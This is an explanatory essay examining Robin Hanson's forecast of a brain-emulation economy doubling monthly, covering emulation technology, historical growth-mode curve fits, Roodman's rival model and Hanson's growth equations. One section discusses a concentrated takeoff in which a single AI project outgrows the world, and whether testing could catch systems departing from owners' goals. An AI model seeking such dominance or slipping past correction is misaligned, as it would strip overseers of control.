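# The forecast of a brain-emulation economy that doubles every month

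## What the 2016 forecast says

A brain emulation, or "em", is software that copies the signal processing of a particular human brain closely enough to think and work as that person would. Nobody has built one. *The Age of Em* (2016) uses standard results from economics, physics and computer science to work out what the world might look like if ems existed and were cheap. Its author, Robin Hanson, is an economist at George Mason University and a former research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. He expects that cheap ems would make the world economy double in size every few weeks, compared with about every fifteen years now.

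In the forecast, growth comes from billions of copied workers, each recognizably human in character, who work for competing firms in competing cities. There is no single superintelligent machine. The economy doubles every month, but it still has ordinary wages, rents, factories and trade.

### How an emulation would work

Hanson's talk *The Age of Em*, which covers the same ground as the book, compares brain emulation to moving old software to a new computer. One way to do this is to study the old program, guess how it works and write something similar for the new machine. The other is to write an emulator, which makes the new machine behave like the old one, and then move the program across without understanding it. Brain emulation applies the second approach to a person.

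Emulating a brain would take three technologies. The first is fast, cheap computers that do many calculations in parallel. The second is a way to scan a particular brain in fine enough spatial and chemical detail to see which types of cell are where and what they connect to. The third is a model of each kind of brain cell that describes how it takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out. Someone with all three could build a model with the same input-output behaviour as the original brain, attach eyes, ears, hands and a mouth, and talk to it. The emulation would remember being the human up to the moment of the scan, so somebody would have to convince it that it was now an emulation.

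Computing hardware, brain scanning and cell models are not yet good enough for emulation. Hanson guesses that all three could be within roughly a century. The date depends on how much detail of the brain's structure the models need, since finer detail takes longer to model and needs more computing. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2008, he expected hardware and scanning to be ready in a few decades on existing trends, and thought the cell models might well take longer. His modest evidence for progress on the models included Project Blue Brain, which by December 2006 had mapped and modelled some 10,000 neurons from a rat's neocortex. He granted that there was still far to go. In a *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, the futures researcher Anders Sandberg thinks one can make a fairly strong case that emulation is plausible, but complains that Hanson spent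 too little effort making it. The book mostly assumes the technology and works out the consequences.

It also assumes that emulations stay opaque. Their owners can switch them on or off, copy them, erase them, and run them faster or slower, but can edit them only through a limited set of tweaks. Nobody could transfer one emulation's musical skill to another, for example, because nobody would understand emulations well enough.

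Most of the economic effects in the forecast come from copying. In the 2008 article Hanson supposed that the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. A firm could train one emulation for a job and then make a million copies, which would share its memories and skills up to the moment of copying and live separate lives afterwards. All the emulations copied from one original human form a clan. Hanson expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive clans, and *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review in Reason, describes clans with billions or even trillions of members. Competition among so many able workers would push wages down to subsistence level, close to the cost of keeping an emulation running, which is mainly hardware, energy and cooling. Since factories could make workers as fast as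 machines, a shortage of labour would no longer hold growth back.

Emulations can also run at different speeds. Hanson estimates that the cost of running one rises in proportion to its speed, at least from a millionth of human speed up to a million times human speed. One emulation at 1,000 times human speed costs about as much to run as a thousand at human speed. His typical emulation runs at about 1,000 times human speed, so it experiences one calendar month as about a thousand months, or 83 years.

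Because an emulation is a file, its owners can save it. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes, which is every 0.3 seconds of real time at a speed factor of 1,000. An archive lets someone restore a worker to its state before an accident or a breakdown, but it does not undo anything the worker did to the outside world in the meantime.

### The forecast and its arithmetic

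Hanson forecasts that emulations will become cheap at some point within about a century. He told the interviewer in Klein (2016), *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that the changeover that follows could happen within five years, and in his talk he allowed ten years or less. Then comes a new growth mode, a period in which the world economy grows at a roughly steady exponential rate, as it did under foraging, farming and industry. Hanson expects this one to last only a year or two, after which, he told Klein, "something else may happen, I know not what". He estimates its growth rate from two rough guides, the historical trend in growth rates and the time that today's factories need to duplicate their own mass.

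Doubling time is the calendar time total economic output takes to double. A doubling time of fifteen years means growth of about 5 per cent a year, since 2^(1/15) is about 1.047. An economy that doubles every month grows by a factor of 2^12, or 4,096, in one year and by a factor of 2^24, or about 17 million, in two. In two days it grows by about 5 per cent, as much as the present economy grows in a year.

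This growth would not seem fast to a typical emulation. At 1,000 times human speed, it would live through 83 subjective years between doublings, more than five times as long as people now wait for the economy to double. The whole era would last one or two thousand subjective years.

Most of the 17-million-fold rise in output would be more emulations and more of the equipment that supports them, so it does not imply an equal rise in anyone's comforts. Hanson's article *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015) describes an early period in which most growth comes from making more labour and capital as fast as factories can produce them. The workers themselves would still earn little more than their running costs.

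### How firm the monthly figure is

"Monthly" is a convenient label, but Hanson's estimates of the doubling time have varied widely. Hanson (1998), *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message to a mailing list, gave a wide range whose slow end was only about four times faster than the present economy. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a growth model he first wrote that same year, gave 18 months with deliberately cautious settings and less than six months with slightly bolder ones. Hanson (1998), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, as revised in May 2000, gave much faster numbers. In the abstract of another version, Hanson wrote of a doubling time "measured in days, not years". His most recent figure, from the 2023 blog post *AI Risk Again*, is the slowest since then.

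| Year | Where Hanson gives the figure | Doubling time | Doublings in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | *Long-Run Growth Trends* | one month to four years | 0.25 to 12 |
| 1998 | *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* | 18 months | about 0.7 |
| 2000 | *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | about 23 to 40 |
| 2008 | *Economics Of The Singularity* | a week to a month | 12 to 52 |
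| 2015 | *Brain Emulation Economies* | a month, a week or even faster | 12 to 52 or more |
| 2016 | *The Age of Em* | a few weeks to a month | 12 or more |
| 2023 | *AI Risk Again* | a few months or faster | about 4 or more |

These figures come from different methods and don't all cover the same thing. Some extend a historical pattern, some come from an economic model, and the 2023 figure covers artificial intelligence of any kind, with emulations as one possibility. Their spread still matters because exponential growth magnifies it. Over two years, doubling every three months multiplies output by 256, while doubling every two weeks multiplies it by about 4.5 quadrillion. All the figures imply much faster growth than today's, but they don't establish a doubling time of one month.

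In a passage of the book that Sandberg's review quotes, Hanson puts the chance that events will follow his exact scenario at "much less than one in a thousand". He expects the analysis to be a useful guide in at least 30 per cent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10 per cent overall. Neither percentage is the probability that the economy will double every month, because a future with a six-month doubling time, low wages and large clans could also count as one that the book had usefully informed.

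If the analysis were useful only in futures where its assumptions hold, the two percentages would fit together if the assumptions had about a one-in-three chance of holding, since a third of 30 per cent is 10 per cent. This comparison is rough, because both numbers are minimums and the analysis might also help in futures where some assumption fails. The unconditional figure of 10 per cent depends heavily on whether emulations arrive before other software can do most human work.

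The exact scenario has only a tiny chance of happening because of how Hanson built it. Scenario planners usually sketch several futures to cover a range of possibilities, but Hanson described one in great detail. He chose the most likely option where one stood out and otherwise the one that was simplest to analyse. Sandberg points out that each added detail makes a story more compelling but less likely to come true as told. He treats the scenario as a vivid example from the middle of a cluster of similar futures, and suggests testing it by changing the assumptions and seeing which conclusions still hold.

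### Speed and concentration

Arguments about advanced AI often merge the speed of a transition with how concentrated power becomes during it, but Hanson treats the two separately. In *AI Risk Again* he expects a world economy that doubles every few months or faster. He rejects what its proponents call "foom", in which a single small venture stumbles on one extremely potent innovation and grows more powerful than the rest of the world combined. He had made a similar argument in a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, where he disputed the theory that AI will appear both very quickly and in a very concentrated way.

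A concentrated takeoff is a transition in which one project outgrows the rest of the world combined. In a decentralized transition, many competing and trading parties grow together and none dominates. Either can happen at any pace, because concentration depends on differences between growth rates. If every city and firm doubles monthly, each keeps the share it started with. If one project starts at a thousandth of everyone else's combined size and doubles twice a month while the others double once, its relative size doubles every month and it catches up after ten months. The same could happen in an economy as slow as today's, but a project that doubled every seven and a half years, while everyone else doubled every fifteen, would need 150 years to catch up. A faster economy therefore gives rivals less time to respond to a lead.

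The book partly assumes that the emulation economy would be decentralized. Hanson analyses that economy with supply and demand, and as he says in his talk, using that tool means assuming many buyers and sellers, little regulation and nobody in charge. He adds that when nobody is in charge, things can happen that nobody likes. Because the book partly assumes decentralization, its picture of competing clans and cities cannot by itself show that no single project would take over. Hanson's separate arguments against a takeover rest largely on history, in which innovations and the ventures behind them have nearly always been small compared with the world economy.

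### Correction opportunities

Speed and concentration both affect whether anyone could fix mistakes along the way. Here, a "correction opportunity" (not Hanson's term) means a chance to notice an error, decide on a change and have it take effect before the harm is irreversible.

Suppose a safety agency needs two months to notice a fault in a widely used emulation, one month to agree on a remedy and three months to implement it. Today's economy grows by a little over 2 per cent in six months, while one that doubles monthly grows 64-fold, and the number of faulty copies may grow with it. But an agency staffed by emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would have 500 subjective years in that time. It could finish its thinking almost immediately in calendar time, but would still have to wait for slower steps, such as physical tests, new construction or the consent of ordinary humans.

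In *AI Risk Again*, Hanson judges that a transition lasting roughly a decade gives the usual testing of large computer systems plenty of time to detect when a system's behaviour departs from its owners' goals. His estimate covers only detecting the problem during the transition, while growth is still speeding up. Choosing a remedy and carrying it out take more time, and once the new growth mode has arrived, the economy doubles with each month of delay.

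## Extrapolating from foraging, farming and industry

One of Hanson's two guides to the monthly figure is the world economy's past growth rates. In his reading, each transition between growth modes was short and made growth roughly a hundred times faster. If another transition comes and resembles the earlier ones, the economy's doubling time will fall to weeks.

Hanson worked this out in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. The May 2000 version, the source of most of the figures below, fits curves to historical growth data. Its argument does not depend on brain emulation, and it mentions computers that replace most human labour only near the end, as a possible cause of the next speed-up.

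### Two million years in 54 numbers

The paper models world product, the total value of what the world produces in a year, with 54 estimates that span two million years. Most of them come from the economic historian Bradford DeLong (1998). Nobody measured world product before modern times, so DeLong multiplied estimates of population by estimates of income per person. He inferred the early incomes from how fast population was growing, so they add little independent evidence. For most of history people lived close to subsistence, so the series for that period mostly tracks population.

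Hanson replaced DeLong's figures for the period before 10,000 BC with two newer estimates based largely on genetic evidence: about 10,000 people two million years ago, and about half a million at a date he set at 750,000 BC. These are the only two estimates for more than 99 per cent of the time span.

The recent part of the series also depends on a large judgement call. DeLong estimated that about three-quarters of world spending now goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. He therefore multiplied the growth in output per person since then by an extra factor of four, a choice he described as somewhat arbitrary. This adds two doublings, or about 0.7 percentage points of growth a year over two centuries. Hanson used the version of the series with this adjustment.

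### Two curves through the same history

The simpler of Hanson's two models is a sum of exponentials. Each term stands for one way of growing and has its own starting size and doubling time. A term with a short doubling time can start too small to make a visible difference for a long time, then overtake all the others within a few doublings. Hanson needed four terms to get a good fit, with doubling times of 230,000 years, 860 years, 58 years and 15 years.

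Three of these match familiar eras, but the 58-year term does not. Hanson suspected that it was there only because a plain sum switches quickly from one mode to the next, whereas the industrial revolution was gradual. His other model lets the speed of the switch vary. It uses a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, which combines two quantities that can partly stand in for each other:

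C(x, y, a) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the contribution of the old mode, y is the contribution of the new one, and a controls how they mix. When a is 1, the formula is an ordinary sum. When a is very large, the total is the larger of the two, so the economy switches abruptly. When a is close to zero, the switch takes a very long time.

The combined growth rate is an average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by each mode's size raised to the power a. In Hanson's fit, a is 2.4 for the change from foraging to farming, so a new mode twice as large as the old one has 84 per cent of the weight. For the change from farming to industry, a is only 0.094, and a new mode of the same relative size has about 52 per cent. Hanson interprets the difference to mean that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology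 improved farming.

| | Sum of four exponentials | CES combination of three |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging doubles every | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming doubles every | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unexplained middle term | 58 years | none |
| Industry doubles every | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Average error | 1.8 per cent | 1.7 per cent |
| Next mode doubles every | 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |

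The 6.3-year doubling time for industry is much shorter than the economy's doubling time when Hanson wrote, which was about fifteen years, because in the CES fit the industrial transition is still going on. Industry's contribution does not overtake that of the older modes until 2020, and until then farming's slow growth holds the average down. The fit therefore implies that growth should keep speeding up through this century even if no new mode arrives.

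### From past speed-ups to the next one

To forecast from these fits, Hanson assumes that the size of each speed-up is a random draw from the same distribution, so past speed-ups indicate how large the next one might be.

In the CES fit, output doubled every 909 years under farming and doubles every 6.3 years under industry, so growth is about 144 times faster under industry. If the next mode speeds up growth by the same factor, its doubling time will be 6.3 years (329 weeks) divided by 144, or 2.3 weeks. The change from foraging to farming sped up growth by a factor of about 246, which would give a doubling time of 1.3 weeks instead.

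Hanson gets his third sample by treating the evolution of animal brains as an even earlier growth mode. Fossils suggest that the largest animal brain doubled in size about every 34 million years over the past 550 million years. Growth under foraging was about 150 times faster, and the same speedup over industry would give the next mode a doubling time of a little over two weeks.

The sum of exponentials starts from a doubling time of 15 years and gives a much wider range of results. Its two largest speed-ups give doubling times of about three and five weeks. But the 58-year term splits the industrial revolution into two smaller speed-ups, of 15-fold and 4-fold. Another 15-fold speed-up would shorten the doubling time to one year, and another 4-fold speed-up only to four years.

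The longest doubling time from the sum is 80 times the shortest, while those from the CES model all lie within a factor of two. Hanson preferred the CES model and called its result "a remarkably precise estimate". I think the precision comes from the formula, because the two models have the same number of adjustable parameters and fit almost equally well. The difference between two weeks and four years depends mostly on whether the industrial revolution is counted as one transition or two.

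In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson used rounded figures instead of curve-fitting. The foraging economy doubled every 250,000 years, the farming economy every 900 and the industrial economy every 15, so growth sped up about 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. He concluded that the economy would soon double in "a week to a month", and that it would reach this pace about five years after the first clear signs of the change.

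A range of a week to a month is faster than his own figures give. Dividing fifteen years by 250 gives about three weeks, and dividing it by 60 gives three months. His range fits better with a starting point of about six years, the CES figure for industry. Monthly doubling needs a 180-fold speed-up from fifteen years, which is towards the fast end of the historical range.

### Testing the fits on later growth

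Hanson checked his models by refitting them to the data up to 1900 and comparing their predictions for the next hundred years with what happened. World product grew 37-fold between 1900 and 2000. The sum of exponentials predicted 35-fold growth. The CES model predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the industrial takeover at about 2060 instead of 2020. Yet it estimated industry's doubling time at 6.4 years, almost the same as the 6.3 years from the full data. Hanson concluded that the models estimate growth rates better than dates.

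By 1900 the industrial transition was well under way, so this test cannot show whether anyone could have seen it coming. A harder test is to imagine a forecaster in 1700 who knew Hanson's fitted values for the earlier eras and nothing about industry. Dividing farming's doubling time of 909 years by each of the two earlier speed-ups gives a next doubling time between 3.7 and 6 years. That is close to the fitted 6.3 years, but the fifteen years that people actually experienced is two and a half to four times as long. The forecast of the date would have been much worse, because assuming that farming would last for as many doublings as foraging puts its end around AD 3200.

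The CES model does poorly when checked against growth since 2000. Its fitted values imply that output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), it only doubled. Roodman's series leaves out DeLong's allowance for new kinds of goods, but adding it at its earlier pace would raise the figure only to about 2.3. The two-week forecast depends on a 6.3-year doubling time that has yet to appear in the world economy. Starting from the observed doubling time of fifteen years instead gives a forecast of three weeks to three months.

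### Where "a year or two" comes from

Hanson estimates the length of the new era by counting the doublings in earlier ones. In the IEEE Spectrum article he counts nine under foraging, seven under farming and ten so far under industry. Before humans appeared, brain size doubled about 16 times. If the next era also lasts between seven and 16 doublings, and each takes a month, it will be over in seven to 16 months. In his talk, Hanson gives the length as "a year or two".

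Two full years of monthly doubling would require 24 doublings, more than in any of the earlier eras. Output grows 128-fold after seven doublings, about 65,000-fold after 16, and about 17 million-fold after 24. If the economy doubled every three months instead, seven to 16 doublings would take between 21 months and four years.

In 2008 Hanson said only that eras might, for some unknown reason, contain similar numbers of doublings. The 2000 paper offers a partial explanation. A new way of growing may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, or a larger economy may have more chances to discover one. Either would explain why transitions happen only after the economy has grown, but not why the number of doublings should be similar in each era.

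The 2000 paper uses the same counting to date the next transition. Its dates range from 1963 to 2162, depending on the model and the era used for comparison, and three of them had already passed when Hanson wrote. In 2008 he said the transition was either overdue or due by around 2075.

### A very small sample

There have been only two speed-ups between economies, or three if brain growth is included, which is too few to predict the next one precisely. A rough calculation can use just the two economic transitions in the CES fit. If speed-ups follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a standard 95 per cent prediction interval for the next doubling time runs from about an hour and a half to seven years. At seven years, the new economy would grow no faster than the industrial economy does in that fit.

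Adding the brain-growth era narrows the interval to between half a week and seven weeks. Most of the apparent precision therefore depends on treating brain evolution as the same kind of process as economic growth. Hanson notes that brain size is not directly comparable, because its growth is not obviously growth in world product. He also had to decide which periods count as growth modes, and he had already seen the historical curve when he did.

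### How bad the ancient data are

The researcher Ben Garfinkel checked the sources of the data on early growth and concluded, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), that most of the data from before modern times are extremely unreliable. He mainly criticizes a well-known 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, which argues that growth accelerated smoothly over most of history. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all trace back to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

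Hanson's series has the same problem, because its population figures for those millennia come from DeLong, who took them from Kremer. Other sources would not help much. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a survey of the available datasets from What We Owe the Future, describes the approach behind all six candidate datasets as broadly "educated guess-work".

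Errors in the early figures weaken Hanson's argument less than this suggests, at least for the average growth rate of each era. In the CES fit, output doubled about 7.6 times during nearly 7,000 years of farming. If the starting figure is wrong by a factor of two, that adds or removes one doubling and changes the 909-year doubling time by about 15 per cent at most. A tenfold error in the population of two million years ago could lengthen the foraging doubling time by around 60 per cent. Errors of that size would change the 246-fold speed-up from foraging to farming, but not eliminate it.

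They matter much more for the shape of growth within each era. Hanson's forecast assumes that growth was roughly steady under foraging and again under farming, but the data are too poor to show whether it was. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he agrees that the evidence on foragers and early farmers is "pretty poor".

### One smooth curve instead of separate eras

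Kremer's theory has no separate eras. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. Growth therefore speeds up continuously as the economy gets larger. A simple equation for this is

growth rate = s × Y^B

where Y is the size of the economy and s and B are constants. If B is zero, growth is ordinary exponential growth. If B is above zero, a larger economy grows faster.

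In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, added random shocks and depreciation to a version of this equation and fitted it to world product since 10,000 BC. He estimated B at about 0.55. Without the shocks, each doubling then takes about 68 per cent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time and output becomes infinite. The median date for infinite output is 2047.

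Roodman does not expect infinite output, which would break the laws of physics. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest and could either boom or collapse. In one of his simulations, output takes off, then falls to zero as growth uses up natural resources.

His curve follows the historical data closely, with most observations falling between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the fitted model's predictions. On his graph, the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like "gentle ripples". If this describes history correctly, there may be no growth modes to extrapolate.

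In Hanson's new mode, the economy doubles every month for a year or so, whereas on the smooth curve growth passes through that rate and keeps accelerating. With B at 0.55, the curve reaches infinity about three months after the start of the first doubling that takes a month. Real growth would have to depart from the curve before then, but nothing in the equation implies that it would settle at one doubling a month.

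### The case for separate eras

The smooth curve fits the past two centuries poorly. Roodman refitted his model to the data before each date and checked how well it predicted the next observation. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. All four observations since 1990 were at low percentiles. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise finds that growth over the last half-century fell far behind the long-term trend. This is roughly the pattern to expect if growth jumped to a new level during industrialisation and then stayed there.

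Simpler versions of the smooth curve have done worse. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extrapolated that world population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. But Roodman notes that population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The best smooth curve that Hanson tried reached infinite output in 2004 and had an average error of 10 per cent, compared with less than 2 per cent for his own growth-mode models. The comparison is biased towards his models, though, because each has eight adjustable parameters and a simple smooth curve has three.

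The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a similar point about parameters in the discussion under Garfinkel's essay. He added that three plain exponentials fit the data very badly after 1500, the period with the best data. Garfinkel replied that even these data are unreliable. The arrival of American crops such as potatoes and maize may also have caused much of the population growth at the start of the period, which would make it a poor guide to the underlying trend.

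Garfinkel's stronger argument for separate eras is based on how people lived. Foragers who moved around could not build up much capital, while farmers could, and farming economies grew as people cleared land, spread better crops and acquired more animals. Industrial economies have fossil fuels, fast transport and organised research. Each kind of economy could plausibly have had its own typical growth rate.

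Christiano accepted this for the move to farming, where the food people produced could overtake the food they found. He was less convinced about industry, because a long list of differences between farming and industrial societies explains a sudden jump only if there is a reason for them all to change together. Garfinkel offered the economic historian Robert Allen's account as one possible reason. In it, growing trade raised English wages, which together with cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and the machines eventually led to sustained research and growth.

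Garfinkel came to find the two views about equally plausible. This only partly supports Hanson, because among the alternatives to the smooth curve, Garfinkel thinks uneven growth below a rough upper limit in each era is more likely than a series of clean exponentials. A future era could then have a much higher limit without the economy growing steadily at that limit.

Hanson also looks to archaeology for support. In his blog post, he says growth should have sped up smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until about 5,000 years ago, with no separate revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. He cites evidence of stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later sites. These finds count against a sudden revolution 50,000 years ago, but a single smooth curve would also predict gradual change.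 They are also in tension with his CES fit, in which most of the change from foraging to farming takes only about 2,400 years.

### How far the pattern can be pushed

Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, by Holden Karnofsky, points out that both views of history lead to a dramatic acceleration this century when extended forward. Karnofsky sees no strong reason why growth modes should follow a regular pattern in timing or speed, though he considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess if they do. Hanson's wording became more cautious as he revised the paper. In May 2000 he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century. The later version that Karnofsky quotes has "could see", and its abstract says that the evidence "weakly suggests" a new mode.

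The economy's growth rate has risen enormously at least once, during industrialisation, and probably also when farming began. A few generations of fairly steady growth therefore don't make a forecast of much faster growth absurd. History is compatible with a next doubling time of weeks, months or a few years, and gives no strong reason to single out a month.

Extending the pattern further soon produces impossible growth rates. If the mode after monthly doubling were another 150 times faster, the economy would double about every five hours. Roodman observes that a cascade of such revolutions would lead to a singularity, just as his smooth curve does. Hanson expects growth to run into fundamental physical limits within a few decades at most. But physical limits could also stop the economy one step earlier, before it doubled in a month, and the economist Bryan Caplan is among those who doubt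 that it could grow that fast. Whether it could depends on how quickly workers and factories can make more of themselves, which can't be determined from past growth rates.

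## Why copying workers speeds up growth

Factories can make machines much faster than people can raise and train new workers to use them. This limits how much extra machinery is worth having. As Hanson put it in the 2012 conference talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, a worker with 1,000 machines is not much more productive than the same worker with 500. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital.

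Suppose output is the square root of the product of the number of workers and the number of machines. Doubling the machines alone raises output by 41 per cent, and it takes four times as many machines to double output. If the number of workers doubles along with the machines, output doubles, however large the economy already is. Brain emulations would make it possible to double both, because a factory that makes the computers they run on is in effect making workers.

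For most of the past 10,000 years, growth produced more workers because a richer economy supported more people. According to Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, the demographic transition broke this link in the late nineteenth century, as birth rates stopped rising with output. Emulations would restore the link, and adding a worker would take as long as building a computer rather than raising a child.

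Few other technologies could speed up growth as much as copying workers. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, argued that improving one input usually does little for the whole economy, because other inputs soon limit growth. Making electricity almost free would have only a minor short-term effect, since most of what consumers pay for is transporting it. A technology that made the whole economy grow very fast would have to raise the return on nearly every kind of investment. The best candidate is one that supplies labour, because nearly everything needs it. Hanson notes in his IEEE Spectrum article that wages directly account for about two-thirds of all income in rich countries, while farming, mining, energy and construction each make up only a few per cent of the economy.

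### Hanson's growth model

Hanson put numbers on this idea in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. His simplest model starts from a standard production function, a formula for how much an economy can produce from its inputs:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour and M is ordinary computers. K is all other capital, including education and training. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If β is 0.5, for example, 1 per cent more capital raises output by about 0.5 per cent. To keep his estimates cautious, Hanson makes the three exponents add up to less than one, so output less than doubles when every input doubles.

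Labour is the sum of human work and work by machines intelligent enough to replace a person:

L = H + U

Ordinary computers complement human workers, so having more of them makes each worker more valuable. Intelligent machines substitute for human workers because they do the same work. Running emulations faster adds little to growth by itself, since an emulation's cost rises in proportion to its speed.

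Machine workers are too expensive at first, so nobody makes any. During this period, wages rise with output per person, as they have in the industrial era, and computers keep getting cheaper. Eventually a computer earns as much doing a person's job as it does in ordinary computing, and investors start to build machine workers. From then on, they divide computers between the two uses so that both earn the same, and wages follow the price of computers.

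Hanson then works out the steady growth rate of output:

growth = (a + α' × h + γ' × p) / (1 − β − γ')

Here a is the growth rate of general technology, h is the growth rate of the human population and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. Before machine workers arrive, α' and γ' equal α and γ. Afterwards, α' is zero and γ' is α + γ, because the economy now makes labour out of computers.

Copying workers speeds up growth in two ways. Labour no longer depends on a slowly growing population and gets cheaper as fast as computers do, which raises the numerator of the fraction that gives the growth rate. The economy can also use its output to make more labour, which lowers the denominator.

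### From 4.3 to 45 per cent a year

In Hanson's main example α is 0.25, β is 0.5 and γ is 0.02. General technology improves by 1 per cent a year, the human population grows by 1.5 per cent, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of 34.7 per cent a year. Without machine workers, the growth rate is

(1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3 per cent a year

and with them it is

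(1 + 0.27 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45 per cent a year.

The doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months.

Most of this speed-up comes from cheaper computers. If computer prices stayed constant, the same formula would give 2.9 per cent growth without machine workers and 4.3 per cent with them. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson wrote that the ability to make workers as fast as needed could by itself "easily double or quadruple" growth rates, but his cautious model supports an increase of only about 50 per cent.

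He also tried several variations:

| Setting | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| No machine workers | 16 years |
| Machine workers, main example | 18 months |
| Some jobs stay human (α' is 0.05 instead of zero) | 27 months |
| All three exponents 20 per cent larger | under 6 months |
| Technology improves with experience | no steady rate, growth keeps accelerating |

In the third row, humans keep the jobs where customers want a person, perhaps for the status of having human servants. The fourth row uses a lower growth rate for general technology so that the economy before machine workers still grows at about today's rate.

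In the last row, general technology improves as the economy accumulates production experience, and computers get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. Hanson sets the strength of these effects so that the economy without machine workers doubles every 16 years. Lowering the human exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 then cuts the doubling time to 13 months, and lowering it to 0.24 removes any limit on the growth rate. In the main model, lowering the exponent to 0.241 shortens the doubling time only to 14 years.

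This variant is too sensitive to take literally. Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) puts capital's share of income in American private business at 33 per cent in 2000 and 42 per cent in 2023. Not all of that increase went to computers, but labour's share fell by far more than one percentage point and growth didn't accelerate explosively.

Hanson's more detailed models let machines take over one type of job after another. Suppose computer prices halve every two years, output per person grows by 22 per cent a year, and people's advantage over machines is three times as large in the 75th-percentile job as in the 25th. Machines then go from doing a quarter of all job types to doing three-quarters in four years. In the IEEE Spectrum article, he compares jobs to a landscape that a rising sea slowly covers. For emulations, most of that landscape is a plateau, because a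 copy of a human brain is about as good as a human at almost every task. Once emulations are cheap enough to do the first of these jobs, a small further fall in costs makes them cheap enough to do most jobs.

### What monthly doubling would need

In the cautious model, the economy doubles every 18 months. For it to double every month with the other settings unchanged, computer prices would have to halve about every five weeks instead of every two years.

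Raising all three exponents by 28 per cent, and adjusting general technology as Hanson did, also gives a doubling time of one month. The exponents then add up to 0.986 after machine workers arrive. At 30 per cent the total passes one and the formula no longer gives a steady growth rate. Going from a 20 to a 30 per cent increase therefore takes the forecast from a doubling time of about six months to growth with no upper limit on its rate, and economists don't know the exponents precisely enough to single out one month. Growth theorists often assume that doubling all inputs at least doubles output, which would put the economy at or beyond the top of this range.

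In that case the economy could grow only as fast as it could build more of its own capital. Hanson's model can't give that limit, because he assumes new capital is ready for use immediately and never wears out.

An economy that doubles every month grows at a continuous rate of about 830 per cent a year. Even if it invested everything it produced, its capital could be worth only about six weeks of output. Jones and Tonetti start their simulations with capital worth two and a half years of output, so each dollar of capital would have to produce about 20 times as much as it does now. Plentiful labour would help, since it could keep every machine busy, but much of the gain would have to come from equipment that is far cheaper to build. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that a $30,000 humanoid robot would earn back its price in about six weeks at today's wages. But competition among robots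 and emulations would soon lower those wages, and robots are only part of what the economy would need to build.

### Why wages fall and owners get rich

Suppose it costs a dollar an hour to run an emulation and employers pay five dollars an hour for its work. Anyone with a suitable emulation can run another copy and make four dollars an hour. People keep adding copies until the wage falls to about the cost of running one. Hanson expects nearly all wages to fall to about four times the cost of hardware and utilities or less by the time roughly 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs and developers have found 1,000 useful tweaks to the emulated minds.

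In the main example of the growth model, wages halve every two years, in step with computer prices, while the number of machine workers doubles about every ten months. After five years, output is about nine times as large and there are 54 times as many machine workers. Each earns 18 per cent of the original wage, which still covers the cost of its hardware because hardware prices have fallen by the same proportion.

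Human workers would face the same falling wages, but their food and housing would not get cheaper as fast as computers do. Hanson expects that most people could no longer live on their wages. They could live on investments instead, since the return on capital would be about as high as the growth rate. A thousand dollars that doubled every month would become about four million in a year. As Caplan explains at Econlib, people's consumption could stay far above subsistence because they would own land, capital and large numbers of robots. This is true on average, but someone who owned nothing but their labour would have no such income.

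Hanson expects wages to take a larger share of world income in the emulation economy than they do now because, although each worker would earn little, there would be an enormous number of workers. They would spend most of their pay on running costs, so the owners of the equipment would end up with much of the wage bill.

The economist Pascual Restrepo is more optimistic about human pay. His paper *We Won't be Missed* (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. A person's wage then settles at no more than the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Labour's share of income falls towards zero as computing grows, but the total that human workers earn never drops below its level before the change. This is because a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce as much as they used to, so if markets are efficient, they must earn at least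 that much in the wider economy.

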